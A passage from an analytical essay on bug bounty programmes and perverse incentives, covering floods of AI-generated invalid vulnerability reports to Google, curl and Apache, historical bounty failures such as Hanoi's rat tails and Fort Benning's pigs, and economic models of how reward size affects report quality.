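Google has more money than volunteer projects do, but its bounty programme has also drawn invalid reports. It launched a bounty for its open-source software in August 2022, with rewards from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). The bounty covers projects such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. In a post quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), it blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority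 of which are not valid".

Google's pause does not cover all reports. The company still accepts those about its supply chain, meaning the settings and systems through which its code reaches users, and people can still report some flaws in its cloud software to a separate programme. Google will process everything sent before October and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Google had first tried a milder rule, which from March required stronger proof for some classes of project, such as a crash that its own testing service could reproduce. CSO Online (2026) reported this as an end to AI-generated submissions, but the rule it quoted set a standard of proof and did not ban any tool. Google did not publish the number of reports before or after the change, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the rule had no effect or only slowed the junk submissions.

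The phrase "vast majority" doesn't show how bad the reports to Google were. It would also have been true of curl's reports in the spring of 2026, when Stenberg was praising their quality, because so many of them described ordinary bugs. If Google's reviewers counted such reports as invalid, the reports they received may have been much like curl's. If they were reading about functions that do not exist, the reports were far worse.

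Side Channels, a personal blog on security research, argued in spring 2026 that large, well-defended projects were now getting overwhelming numbers of real reports, while small ones were still getting slop. The Linux kernel's experience supports this view. Its security team had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and Willy Tarreau, one of its members, said that most were correct. Google's experience fits less well, because it has as many security engineers as anyone, yet six months later it was complaining about invalid reports.

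Google closed one channel, presumably because the junk reports took too long to read, but it still pays for flaws reported through others. It paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

Researchers could report flaws in software from the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j and many other open-source projects, either directly, for no money, or through huntr.com, a site that pays its own bounties. This allows a rare comparison between paid and unpaid routes. In *huntr.com discontinued*, the foundation said that most reports from every route now involved a language model in some way, but that those from huntr.com were especially sloppy. It stopped accepting them. If reports from the paying site were worse while everybody had the same AI tools, that suggests payment was a cause, and it is more direct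 evidence than anything in curl's figures. But the foundation gave no counts, and huntr.com may attract less experienced people for other reasons.

Apache also wondered whether the flood had come from other bounty programmes closing. That would matter because each closure would move junk submissions to another programme. Closures can't explain the start of Log4j's surge, which began in December, before curl stopped paying. There is no evidence either way for the later cases.

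### A T-shirt for four contributions

Small rewards can also draw worthless claims. Hacktoberfest, a yearly event organised by the cloud company DigitalOcean, encourages people to contribute to open-source software. In 2020 it offered a T-shirt to the first 75,000 people who made four pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer accepts or declines. Anyone could send one to any public project on GitHub, and it counted unless a maintainer marked it as spam or invalid.

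Maintainers who had never agreed to take part had to decline pull requests that added a stray word to a help page. Within days DigitalOcean changed the rules so that a pull request counted only if the project had opted in and a maintainer had merged it, approved it or labelled it as accepted. In 2023 the organisers replaced the shirt with digital rewards.

Unlike a bug bounty, Hacktoberfest originally rewarded any pull request that wasn't rejected. This explains the spam of 2020, because people could expect a shirt even for a worthless request if nobody objected. As in the bounty programmes, the burden fell on the people who had to read the submissions, in this case unpaid maintainers, while DigitalOcean paid for the shirts.

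Many of the requests are still on GitHub, so the spam certainly happened. Its scale is less certain because people can disagree about whether a request was spam or a clumsy first attempt, and the event was meant to attract beginners, such as someone correcting a spelling mistake.

### Rats, pigs and cobras

Bounties on animals are the standard examples of people manufacturing what a bounty pays for, but the evidence behind the three most popular examples differs greatly.

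In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi offered one cent for every dead rat, with the tail as proof. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. The catchers had cut off the tails and released the animals into the sewers, where they could breed. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the episode from colonial archives and also found reports of people raising rats for the reward. The tailless live rats are a clear case of manufactured claims, because the government had paid for their tails without getting dead rats. The record is good evidence that the fraud took place, but it doesn't show what proportion of the tails came from live rats or whether the city ended up with more rats than it would have had otherwise.

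The officials in Hanoi accepted the false tails and paid for them, whereas curl lost only time to false reports.

In 2007 and 2008, Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, tried to reduce its wild pig population by paying hunters $40 for each tail, but the population went up. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army at the bounty price. The field researchers who studied the scheme concluded that this cheating was not the main cause of the increase, though popular versions of the story tend to dwell on it.

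Hunters put out feed to lure the pigs, and the better-fed sows had more young, more of which survived. Hunters also preferred large males, which make good trophies, and tended to pass over females and juveniles. Since one male can mate with many sows, shooting males does very little to slow a population's growth. Wild pigs breed fast, so their numbers might have risen without any bounty, but the effect of the feed links the rise to the scheme.

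Most of the trouble with the Army's pig bounty came from hunters putting their effort into the wrong pigs. A hunter who handed in the tail of a big boar had killed a real pig and earned the $40 honestly. The Army could have checked every tail for fraud and still ended up with more pigs than it started with. Good triage doesn't solve the same problem in software bounties, because triage checks whether a reported flaw is real, not whether bug hunters are looking in the places that matter.

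In the best-known story, which is also the weakest, British officials in Delhi offer a reward for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. When the officials find out and cancel the reward, the breeders release their snakes, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert told the story in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, which gave perverse incentives their popular name, the cobra effect. The idea is much older. Mark Twain joked in his autobiography that, as any government could tell you, the way to increase the snakes in India is to pay a bounty on them.

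In 2025 the Friends of Snakes Society searched for evidence of the original events and found no record from the period of any cobra-breeding business or prosecutions. It traced the story to an 1873 newspaper article, which reported the breeding only as an allegation. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society looked into the rumours and judged that breeding cobras in captivity was "highly improbable". Madras did restrict its snake bounty to cobras in 1873 and halve the payment to one anna, but because of the cost.

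The society has a stake in the question, because it wants people to stop using the term, which it regards as a colonial slander on Indians. A failure to find records also does not prove that no one kept a few cobras to claim the bounty. But a large fraud against a government that kept detailed records should have left some paperwork, so it is safest to treat the Delhi story as a fable.

The table below grades the cases on whether worthless claims arrived and, separately, on how well anyone measured them. It omits the Internet Bug Bounty because junk submissions were not that programme's stated problem.

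| Case | Evidence that it happened | Evidence of how much |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne and Bugcrowd, to 2015 | Good | Good, though "invalid" is a loose category |
| Log4j, 2024 to 2026 | Good | Good for volume, a rough estimate for the valid share |
| Node.js, winter 2025–26 | Good | Fair: one month's count and no valid share |
| Bugcrowd, March 2026 | Good | Poor: a percentage with no starting number |
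| Google, October 2026 | Good | Poor: no numbers |
| Apache and huntr.com | Good | Poor: no numbers |
| Hacktoberfest, 2020 | Good | Poor: no agreed definition of spam |
| Hanoi, 1902 | Good | Poor |
| Fort Benning, 2007–08 | Fair for the false tails, good for the rise in pigs | Poor for the false tails |
| Delhi cobras | Very poor | None |

### Why famous failures are a biased sample

These cases were chosen because they failed, so they don't show that bounties usually fail. An organisation that closes a bounty has to tell its hunters why, and the notice becomes a news story, while a programme that had an ordinary year has nothing to announce. HackerOne alone was hosting programmes for hundreds of organisations in 2016, and nobody has published what share of bounties ran into serious trouble.

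The recent cases also refer to one another, which makes them weaker evidence about causes than the same number of independent cases would be. ZCG, which funds work on the cryptocurrency Zcash, retold the curl story at some length in the notice closing its bounty. The Log4j maintainer and Bugcrowd also cited curl. These organisations had problems of their own, but they may have taken their explanation from curl. Maintainers who have read about curl know what to call their bad reports and know that dropping the reward is a respectable response. When Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments in April 2026, heise online's *Due to AI* described it as the latest in a series.

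Stories also get exaggerated as people retell them. According to Bugcrowd, none of the 20 submissions curl received in early 2026 identified a vulnerability, but TechRadar reported that finding for only seven of the 20. The error is small, but it arose within months, about events that Stenberg had documented in public. The cobra story has had 150 years to accumulate such errors.

The platforms have the opposite bias. They sell bounty programmes and triage, so they have reason to describe the flood as something a good platform can manage. Intigriti, which claims that the ratio is stable, has an interest in reassuring its customers.

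Some bounties have worked. Laszka and colleagues cite a study by Finifter and others of the programmes for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which found that paying outsiders was a more cost-effective way to find flaws than hiring full-time security researchers. The study compares the bounties with what the payer would have done instead, which makes it a better test than most of the failures had. However, it was carried out well before AI-written reports appeared, and browser makers have engineers on staff who can review the submissions.

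The security company Sophos has received 7,091 submissions to its public bounty programme since December 2017 and paid for 1,343 of them, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. About 81% therefore earned nothing. Sophos still defends the programme and says eight years of practice have left it better prepared for AI than a new programme would be. Its paid share of 19% is not far above the 15% that curl confirmed in its first five years, and the same figures could have been presented as evidence of another bounty overwhelmed by junk.

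## Why do people send worthless reports when only valid ones are paid?

A bug bounty pays only for flaws that triage confirms. Four out of five reports to Sophos earned their senders nothing, and curl's reporters did worse, even though both programmes' terms were public. People send worthless reports partly because sending one takes very little effort. The other reasons have to do with what senders know about their own reports and what they want besides money.

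### The sender's sum

Suppose a hunter has noticed something odd in a program and is deciding whether to report it. Let *p* be the chance that triage accepts the report, *R* the reward, and *c* the cost of preparing the report, including the hunter's time. (In the payroll firm's sum, *c* was the firm's cost of reading a report. From here on it is the sender's cost.) A hunter who cares only about money sends the report when

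*p* × *R* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *R*.

The time a hunter spent noticing an oddity isn't a cost of reporting it, because that time is gone whether or not they report it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) also treats a hunter's expected payoff as probability times reward, but leaves out costs for lack of good data on them.

In an invented example, the payroll firm pays $500 for a valid report, and a hunter needs about an hour, worth $60, to test and write up a finding. A report is then worth sending only if it has at least a 12% chance of being paid. If a language model produces the report for 50 cents instead, the threshold drops to 0.1%. Without the model, the firm would have to raise the reward to $60,000 to lower the threshold that far.

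The table compares the sender's gain with the firm's. As before, a real flaw is worth $2,500 to the firm, and reading each report costs it $100.

| Chance of acceptance | Sender's gain if *c* is $60 | Sender's gain if *c* is $0.50 | Firm's gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $190 | $249.50 | $900 |
| 12% | $0 | $59.50 | $140 |
| 5% | −$35 | $24.50 | $0 |
| 1% | −$55 | $4.50 | −$80 |
| 0.1% | −$59.50 | $0 | −$98 |

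When a report cost $60 to prepare, the firm gained from reading every report a sensible hunter would send. That cost even deterred hunters from sending some reports the firm would have liked to see, those with a 5% to 12% chance of being valid. When the cost fell to 50 cents, hunters sent those reports, which benefited the firm, but they also sent reports with as little as a one in a thousand chance.

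Sending reports in bulk is also profitable when they are cheap to prepare. Somebody with 1,000 findings, each with a 0.2% chance of acceptance, would spend $500 preparing the reports and expect two acceptances, worth $1,000. The firm would spend $100,000 reading them all to find two flaws. It would probably ban the sender long before the thousandth report, but the sender could open another account.

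Fifty cents may be too high an estimate. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes figures from Contrast Security, a security vendor, about an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, about nine cents each. At half an hour per finding, engineers' review time came to $128,000, roughly 400 times the cost of the scan. The scan was not part of a bounty programme, and a vendor may have reasons to make raw scans look expensive, but the gap is so large that review would still cost far more than scanning if these figures were somewhat inaccurate.

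### What a valid report costs to find

At $100 a report, the firm's reading cost for each valid report is $100 divided by the valid share. That is about $667 at a valid share of 15%, which is close to curl's in its early years, and $2,000 at 5%, which is close to curl's in 2025. Adding the $500 reward brings the total at 5% to $2,500, and the firm breaks even.

The sender doesn't take into account the time others spend reading the report. Economists call a burden that one person's decision puts on someone else an externality. At curl, it fell on a small team. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, which comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. With 5% of reports valid, the team therefore spent at least 30 hours for every real vulnerability, and some members might have had only three hours a week for curl.

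The cost of handling a report varies widely around the average. Bugcrowd's founder, Ellis (2026), points out in *Needle problem?* that obvious junk is quick to close, but a plausible false report takes a skilled person an hour to disprove. Bugcrowd had designed its queues so that triage would never dismiss a real flaw, and its staff gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, because a false report wastes an hour, while wrongly rejecting a valid one loses the bug and perhaps the researcher. But the approach was practical only while plausible false reports were rare.

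Ellis also reports figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. At the old volume, even the peak rate would have meant only about 420 such reports a month, whereas 24% of 10,000 is 2,400. Microsoft's engineers need at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist, so 2,400 reports a month would keep about 15 of them busy full time.

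The valid share is also an average, so it can mislead a payer who is deciding whether to change the terms. That decision depends on the marginal reports, the ones that the change would add or remove. Suppose the payroll firm gets 100 reports. Careful hunters sent 20 of them, of which 12 are valid. Only three of the other 80 are valid. The valid share is 15%, and the firm gains $20,000 overall. Without the 80 weak reports it would have gained $22,000, despite missing three real flaws. A bounty can therefore be well worth running even when most of the reports aren't worth reading, although the firm has to read them all to find out which ones are.

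Payers could judge this better if they knew how much work went into each accepted finding. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that anyone publishing results from AI bug hunting report the number of raw candidates and the hours spent on validation, as well as the number of findings accepted.

### How carefully a hunter checks

So far we have assumed that the hunter knows the chance *p*. Hunters can find out more by running the attack themselves or reading the programme's rules, and they have to decide how much of this to do. Laszka and colleagues modelled that decision.

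In the model, a hunter spends time *t* looking for flaws and makes *D*(*t*) findings, of which a fraction Φ are valid. The hunter then spends time *v* checking, which settles the validity of *I*(*v*) findings. Both functions flatten out as time increases, because the easy findings and checks come first. The hunter drops the findings that prove invalid and reports the rest, including any they haven't checked. The organisation therefore receives Φ*D*(*t*) valid reports and (1 − Φ)(*D*(*t*) − *I*(*v*)) invalid ones.

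If the bounty is *b* and an hour of the hunter's time is worth *W* elsewhere, the hunter gains

*b*Φ*D*(*t*) − *W*(*t* + *v*).

The checking time *v* appears here only as a cost. A real flaw earns the bounty whether or not the hunter has checked it, and a false one earns nothing either way, so the hunter does best by not checking at all. The organisation values a valid report at *V* and spends *C* on processing each report of either kind, so it gains

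(*V* − *b*)Φ*D*(*t*) − *C*[Φ*D*(*t*) + (1 − Φ)(*D*(*t*) − *I*(*v*))].

The organisation saves *C* each time a hunter checks a finding and drops it because it is false. Both sides benefit from reports of real flaws, but only the organisation loses from false reports.

In the paper's numerical example, one finding in five is real, *V* is 10, and *C* and *W* are both 1. The organisation's best bounty is then 2.07. By the formulas, the hunter gains 0.27 and the organisation gains 0.83. Checking every finding would take half as long as discovering them did. It would save the organisation 1.14, about seven times the 0.16 it would cost the hunter, but because of that cost the hunter doesn't check. Four out of five reports are therefore invalid, even though nobody in the model is dishonest.

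The conclusion that hunters do no checking at all is too strong, because it assumes that checking never makes a real flaw more likely to be accepted. In practice, a hunter who has run the attack can send a working demonstration, which triage staff can confirm more easily. Many people would also be embarrassed to send a false report. Laszka and colleagues had figures for how many reports were invalid but none for how long hunters spent checking. The high invalid rates fit their explanation, but hunters who checked carefully and were bad at it could produce the same rates.

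### Triage errors and inflated severity

In both the sender's calculation and the Laszka model, triage always judges correctly. If triage instead accepts a small share of worthless reports by mistake, a sender can make money from reports they know to be worthless. When a report costs $60 to prepare, this is profitable only if triage accepts more than 12% of worthless reports. When it costs 50 cents, the sender breaks even if triage accepts one in a thousand, and even a very good team might make that many mistakes.

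There is decent evidence that triage is inconsistent. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found 259 pairs of reports with nearly identical content but different outcomes among 9,942 public reports from HackerOne. In 60% of the pairs the better outcome went to the hunter with the higher reputation score, and in 25% to the one with the lower score. In the rest, the scores were equal. The paper suggests that reviewers are more lenient towards people with a good record.

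That may be so, but HackerOne raises a hunter's score when a programme accepts a report, so some of the correlation is automatic. Two similar reports can also deserve different answers. In one pair, both hunters had shown that an attacker could trick visitors into clicking on a hidden page. One company fixed the problem and paid, but the Kubernetes programme rejected the report because a click on its page couldn't change anything sensitive. Both decisions look reasonable. The study shows that hunters can't be sure whether a report will be accepted, which gives them a reason to submit doubtful ones. It doesn't establish how often programmes pay for flaws that don't exist.

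Senders also choose how serious to make a flaw sound. At curl's old rates, a 1% chance of the $10,000 reward for a critical flaw was worth as much as a 20% chance of the $500 minimum, and calling a flaw "critical" takes no extra effort. There is good evidence that reports to curl overstated severity, although the unpaid findings from OSS Scanner overstated it too.

Some of these reports reflect honest disagreement about what a report is worth. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 159 hunters to rate 16 difficulties of the work. Disappointing decisions, such as a lower severity rating or a smaller reward than expected, ranked second, just behind slow replies. Most of these hunters had published at least one report, so they can hardly all have been opportunists.

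### The race to be first

Duplicates usually earn nothing, which gives hunters another reason not to check. Suppose a finding has an even chance of being real and would earn $500 if it is. Checking it would take a day, and there is a 20% chance that somebody else will report it in the meantime. The expected reward is $250 if the hunter sends it immediately and $200 if they check first. The Laszka model includes the time that checking takes, but not this loss.

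*Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (O'Hare and Shepherd, 2020) describes how haste lowers the quality of reports. A hunter in a hurry leaves out essential details, and the payer has to write back and ask for them. Meanwhile, a second hunter may send a much better report of the same flaw, but that report counts as a duplicate. This account is plausible and based on earlier studies, but O'Hare and Shepherd did not measure how much haste lowers quality.

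*Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30 to 40% of submissions to bounty programmes. Duplicates hurt careful hunters most, since someone who has spent two weeks on a real flaw may lose the whole reward, while a bad report that took two minutes leaves its sender with little to lose. AI may have made this worse. In the spring of 2026, Stenberg noticed that curl was receiving duplicates that matched in far more detail than he would expect from two people working separately, and he later attributed duplicates to several people running the same tools.

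Hunters move to newer programmes as their odds of a reward fall. Maillart and colleagues found this pattern in a study of 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The rate of rewarded discoveries fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so the rate after ten weeks would be about 40% of the rate after one week. Flaws found later paid more on average, but not enough to make up for the lower odds. An old programme might therefore be left with a worse mix of senders, though the study can't confirm this because it covered only rewarded reports.

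### Senders who trust their tools

The *p* in the sender's calculation is the sender's own estimate of the chance of being paid. Somebody who is 90% sure that a false report is valid expects to earn $450 from it, and will readily spend $60 preparing it. A small extra cost, such as a deposit, would not deter this person.

Stenberg thinks many of curl's bad reports came from people like this. Brockmeier reports that in his talk in Brussels, Stenberg said many people assume ChatGPT will find a real flaw whenever they ask it to look for one, and feel they ought to report it. He based this on his correspondence with them, and nobody seems to have surveyed people who send junk reports. But greed is an unlikely motive for the false WebSocket report, since the bounty didn't cover it.

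Asking a chatbot to check a finding before submitting it might not have helped a beginner in 2025, because the chatbot would often have called a bad report valid. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the text of HackerOne reports and asked it to judge whether each was valid. It accepted about 72% of the reports that human reviewers had rejected. Some of these described real but unimportant problems, so 72% is not the rate at which it accepts imaginary flaws. The model also could not run the software to test the claims, and newer models may do better.

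### Rewards other than money

Curl received more reports after it stopped paying, so money can't be the whole explanation. The sender's sum can take in other motives with two more terms. Let *r* be whatever an accepted report brings besides cash, such as public credit, and let *g* be whatever the sender gets from sending any report at all, such as practice or a feeling of having helped. The hunter then sends the report when

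*p* × (*R* + *r*) + *g* > *c*.

If *g*, what the sender gains even from a rejected report, is larger than *c*, the cost of producing it, the report is worth sending with no chance of acceptance. *g* had to be substantial when a report cost $60 of somebody's time, but at 50 cents, mild curiosity about the reply is enough. If Bugcrowd was right to suspect security firms of using its triage verdicts to train their AI systems, those firms would be an example.

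Akgul and colleagues provide the best evidence on what hunters want. They asked 159 hunters to rate ten benefits of the work and turned the ratings into a score for each benefit. Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and altruism 0.062, while reputation came near the bottom. To estimate how often hunters would rank one benefit above another, you divide the first benefit's score by the sum of both scores. Hunters would rank money above altruism about 75% of the time, but above learning only 53% of the time.

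Reputation's low rank is surprising. Oyama and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the supply of reports hardly responds to the size of the bounty, and conclude that reputation must be the part of the reward that counts. The survey suggests instead that hunters who aren't chasing money take part to learn and enjoy themselves. Reputation may also have ranked low because the survey defined it narrowly, as things like points on a platform or a following, and listed career prospects separately, or because people are reluctant to admit to wanting fame.

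The researchers recruited most of these hunters through reports published in the first half of 2020. These hunters had shown some skill and were working before chatbots could write a report, so the survey may not describe the people who send junk now.

One hunter interviewed said they sometimes looked for programmes that paid nothing, because flaws were easier to find there. Eighteen of the 24 people interviewed said they learned by reading other hunters' published reports, and four mentioned that you can try a published attack on other programmes. This takes little effort, gives hunters practice and sometimes finds a real flaw, but it can also produce junk. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a report that a company closed as spam because the sender had reused a demonstration from an earlier report.

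Public credit may explain a dispute that Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026). In December 2025 someone reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address whose host name began with a dot. The internet's normal naming system doesn't allow such names, so an attack would need several unlikely conditions. The curl team fixed the bug but declined to publish a CVE for it. In February the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons, asked again in May and June, and agreed with curl on 24 June.

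Stenberg wondered why the CVE mattered so much to the reporter but declined to guess. Credit is the obvious candidate, since curl had stopped paying before the appeal began. But the bounty was still open when the report was submitted, so the reporter may also have hoped for money. Giving in would have created work mostly for people outside the curl team. Stenberg points out that security teams all over the world have to assess every CVE in curl and update their copies.

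## When the pay rises, does the value rise with the output?

A larger reward makes more reports worth sending, but only some of the extra reports will describe real flaws. Anyone considering doubling a bounty wants to know what share will, and people who pay teachers for test scores or researchers for publications face a similar question. Economists have worked out when a higher payment should buy more of the true value, and the effects can be seen in a few cases where payers introduced or changed rewards.

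### Jobs with several tasks

For a long time economists treated risk as the main drawback of paying for results. Someone who sells on commission works harder than someone on a salary, but earns little in a slow month and wants higher average pay to compensate. If risk were the only drawback, an employer who can measure output reliably should nearly always pay for it. Many employers pay a fixed wage anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proposed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that they do so because most jobs include several tasks, and paying for one draws time away from the rest.

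One of their examples is a builder remodelling a house. The homeowner wants the job finished on time, which is easy to check, and done with care, which isn't. Suppose a careless job is worthless, and the builder has limited attention and doesn't mind where it goes. With no bonus, the builder will divide that attention as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing early gives the builder a reason to put all of it into speed, so the best bonus is zero, even though the homeowner can measure the finishing date perfectly.

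The result is extreme because it rests on extreme assumptions. A real builder would not abandon all care for an extra $10. The argument also depends on people doing some work without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy the job up to a point and need extra pay only beyond it. But their theory does explain why penalties for late completion are common in commercial construction and rare in home remodelling, even though delays upset homeowners badly. Commercial buyers can specify and inspect quality, so they can safely pay for speed.

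Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. If we leave out the allowance for risk, the best rate of pay for a measured task is

*v*₁ − *k* × *v*₂.

Here *v*₁ is what one more unit of the measured task is worth to the payer, *v*₂ is what one more unit of the unmeasured task is worth, and *k* is how much of the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. For example, a teacher's pupils might sit a test of basic skills but not of reasoning, with a unit of either worth $1. If the teacher gives up half a unit of reasoning for each extra unit of basic skills, the bonus should be 50 cents per unit of basic skills. If the teacher gives up a whole unit, there should be no bonus. But practising basic skills may make reasoning easier to teach. If each extra unit of basic skills brings half a unit of reasoning with it, *k* is −0.5 and the bonus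 should be $1.50, more than the measured skill is worth by itself.

Critics of test-based pay for teachers assume that *k* is large, and its supporters tend to ignore it. Neither side can settle the matter by studying the test, because *k* depends on how teachers spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating. They offer this as an example of distortion, but their model describes diversion from one useful task to another, so it doesn't fit cheating very well.

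When an employer can separate the tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. A software company with a bounty programme does roughly this when it pays outsiders to find flaws, which it can count, and has salaried engineers review designs and repair code. But the outsiders still have some unmeasured work, most importantly checking their own findings, which takes time away from searching.

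Ownership can also solve the problem. A hamburger franchisee keeps at least 90% of the restaurant's sales revenue, while the salaried manager of a company-owned branch typically gets no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by noting that the franchisee also owns the restaurant's future value, and so has a reason not to ruin it for this month's sales. A bug hunter has similarly strong incentives but no such stake in the software.

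### Measures that also reward the wrong work

The classic theory of incentives treated the measure and the true value as the same thing. The economist Robert Gibbons writes of a "continuing embarrassment" that the theory could not express the title of Kerr's article about rewarding A while hoping for B. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, separated the measure from the true value and described any measure by how much it distorts people's choices and how much risk it makes them bear. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version without risk.

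A worker chooses how much of two activities to do, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The true value is *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ and the measure is *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂, so the *f*s describe what the payer wants and the *g*s what the payer counts. The worker's effort costs half the sum of the squares, ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂², which means that each further unit is harder than the last. The payer offers a fixed sum plus a rate *b* for each unit of the measure. The worker then does *b* × *g*₁ of the first activity and *b* × *g*₂ of the second. Write *f*·*g* for *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂, and *g*·*g* for *g*₁² + *g*₂². The surplus, which is the true value minus the cost of the effort, comes to

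*b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²(*g*·*g*),

and it is largest when *b* = (*f*·*g*) / (*g*·*g*).

Suppose the first activity is looking for real flaws and the second is presenting harmless quirks as flaws so that triage accepts them. Only the first has any value, so *f* is (1, 0). The measure, accepted reports, increases with both activities, but slightly more with the second, so *g* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *f*·*g* is 0.6, *g*·*g* is 1, and the best rate is 0.6.

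| Pay rate | Measured output | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.405 | 0.135 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.125 | −0.225 |

Doubling the rate from 0.6 to 1.2 doubles both the measured output and the true value, but reduces the surplus to zero. In every row, a unit of measured output comes with 0.6 units of true value, so a payer who checked would find that the measure still tracked the true value perfectly. The surplus disappears because the cost of effort grows with the square of the rate, and 64% of that cost goes into dressing up quirks. If the payer could reward the first activity alone, the best rate would be 1 and the surplus would be 0.5.

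These sums subtract the worker's effort no matter who bears it. An employer can recover part of a generous bonus by offering a lower salary, but a bounty programme has no salary to lower. A payer that offers only the rate *b* gains the true value minus the payments, or 0.6*b* − *b*². This gain is largest at a rate of 0.3 and falls to zero at 0.6, the rate that is best for both sides together.

The true value falls as pay rises only if the second activity does harm. Suppose each unit of it reduces the true value by *d* because the payer wastes time reading it. The true value is then *b* × (0.6 − 0.8*d*), which falls as the rate rises if *d* is more than 0.75. This may have happened with the Army's pig bounty at Fort Benning, where hunters seeking tails put out feed that helped the pigs breed. A higher reward can also reduce the true value of a bounty programme if it attracts enough junk reports.

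On Baker's account, a measure is good if paying for it gets people to do valuable things. A high past correlation with the true value doesn't guarantee that. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price, which may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle. A manager paid on earnings might still neglect work whose benefits come only in later years.

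Gibbons cites one case in which value did not rise with output and one in which it did. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, California prepared to close the company's repair business statewide, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. A firm that fitted car windscreens switched its workers from salaries to payment per job, and output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new terms suited a different workforce. Gibbons regards the windscreen firm as an exception, because few jobs are so narrow or so easy to monitor. A customer can see whether a windscreen has been fitted but has to rely on the mechanic to say whether the brakes need repair.

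### Google's higher rewards

A bug bounty falls between the windscreen and brake examples, because experts can check a reported flaw, but only at some expense. In July 2024 Google raised the highest reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, but hardly changed rewards for the least important flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used the company's internal records to study what followed. They did the work at Google, which gave them unusually good data but also meant that their employer had an interest in the answer.

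The paper compares the 18 months before the change with the six months from July to December 2024. It stops there because in 2025 AI tools spread among bug hunters and several rival companies raised their own rewards. The sample contains 957 confirmed flaws from 487 people, though the paper's monthly averages add up to 927. It omits flaws found through special grants and in-person events. The comparison group is 367 flaws from 199 people in two other Google programmes, which had kept their rewards the same since 2022. One covered abuse of Google's services and the other covered its open-source software. Google stopped taking product reports in the open-source programme in October 2026, as Markovic reported.

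The main programme received 35.4 confirmed flaws a month before the change and 48.3 after it, a rise of 37%. The comparison programmes went from 14.9 to 16.5, a rise of 11%. The main programme's rise is too large to attribute to chance, but it could reflect a trend that had already begun. To allow for that, Wang and colleagues fitted one line to the months before July and another to the months after, then estimated the jump between them. They found a jump of 13 flaws a month, with a margin of error running from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. A sharp jump would be surprising in any case, since a serious flaw can take months to find.

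The rise in the total also depends on which products you count. In October 2024 Google created a separate programme for its cloud products, which had supplied about 40% of the flaws, and the announcement may have drawn attention to those products. When Wang and colleagues left the cloud flaws out, the total no longer rose. They mention a large grant that took top hunters away from the rest of the programme that December, which may have hidden an increase. So it is unclear whether higher pay led hunters to report more flaws to Google overall.

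The evidence is stronger for the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues looked separately at flaws in Google's most sensitive systems (the "top tier") and flaws whose reports reviewers had marked as exceptional ("high merit"). For each group they calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 0.2 means a 10% rise in pay goes with 2% more flaws.

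| Confirmed flaws | A month, before | A month, after | Average payment, before | Average payment, after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.2 (2.2 to 32) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 5.66 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.2 (0.7 to 9.0) |

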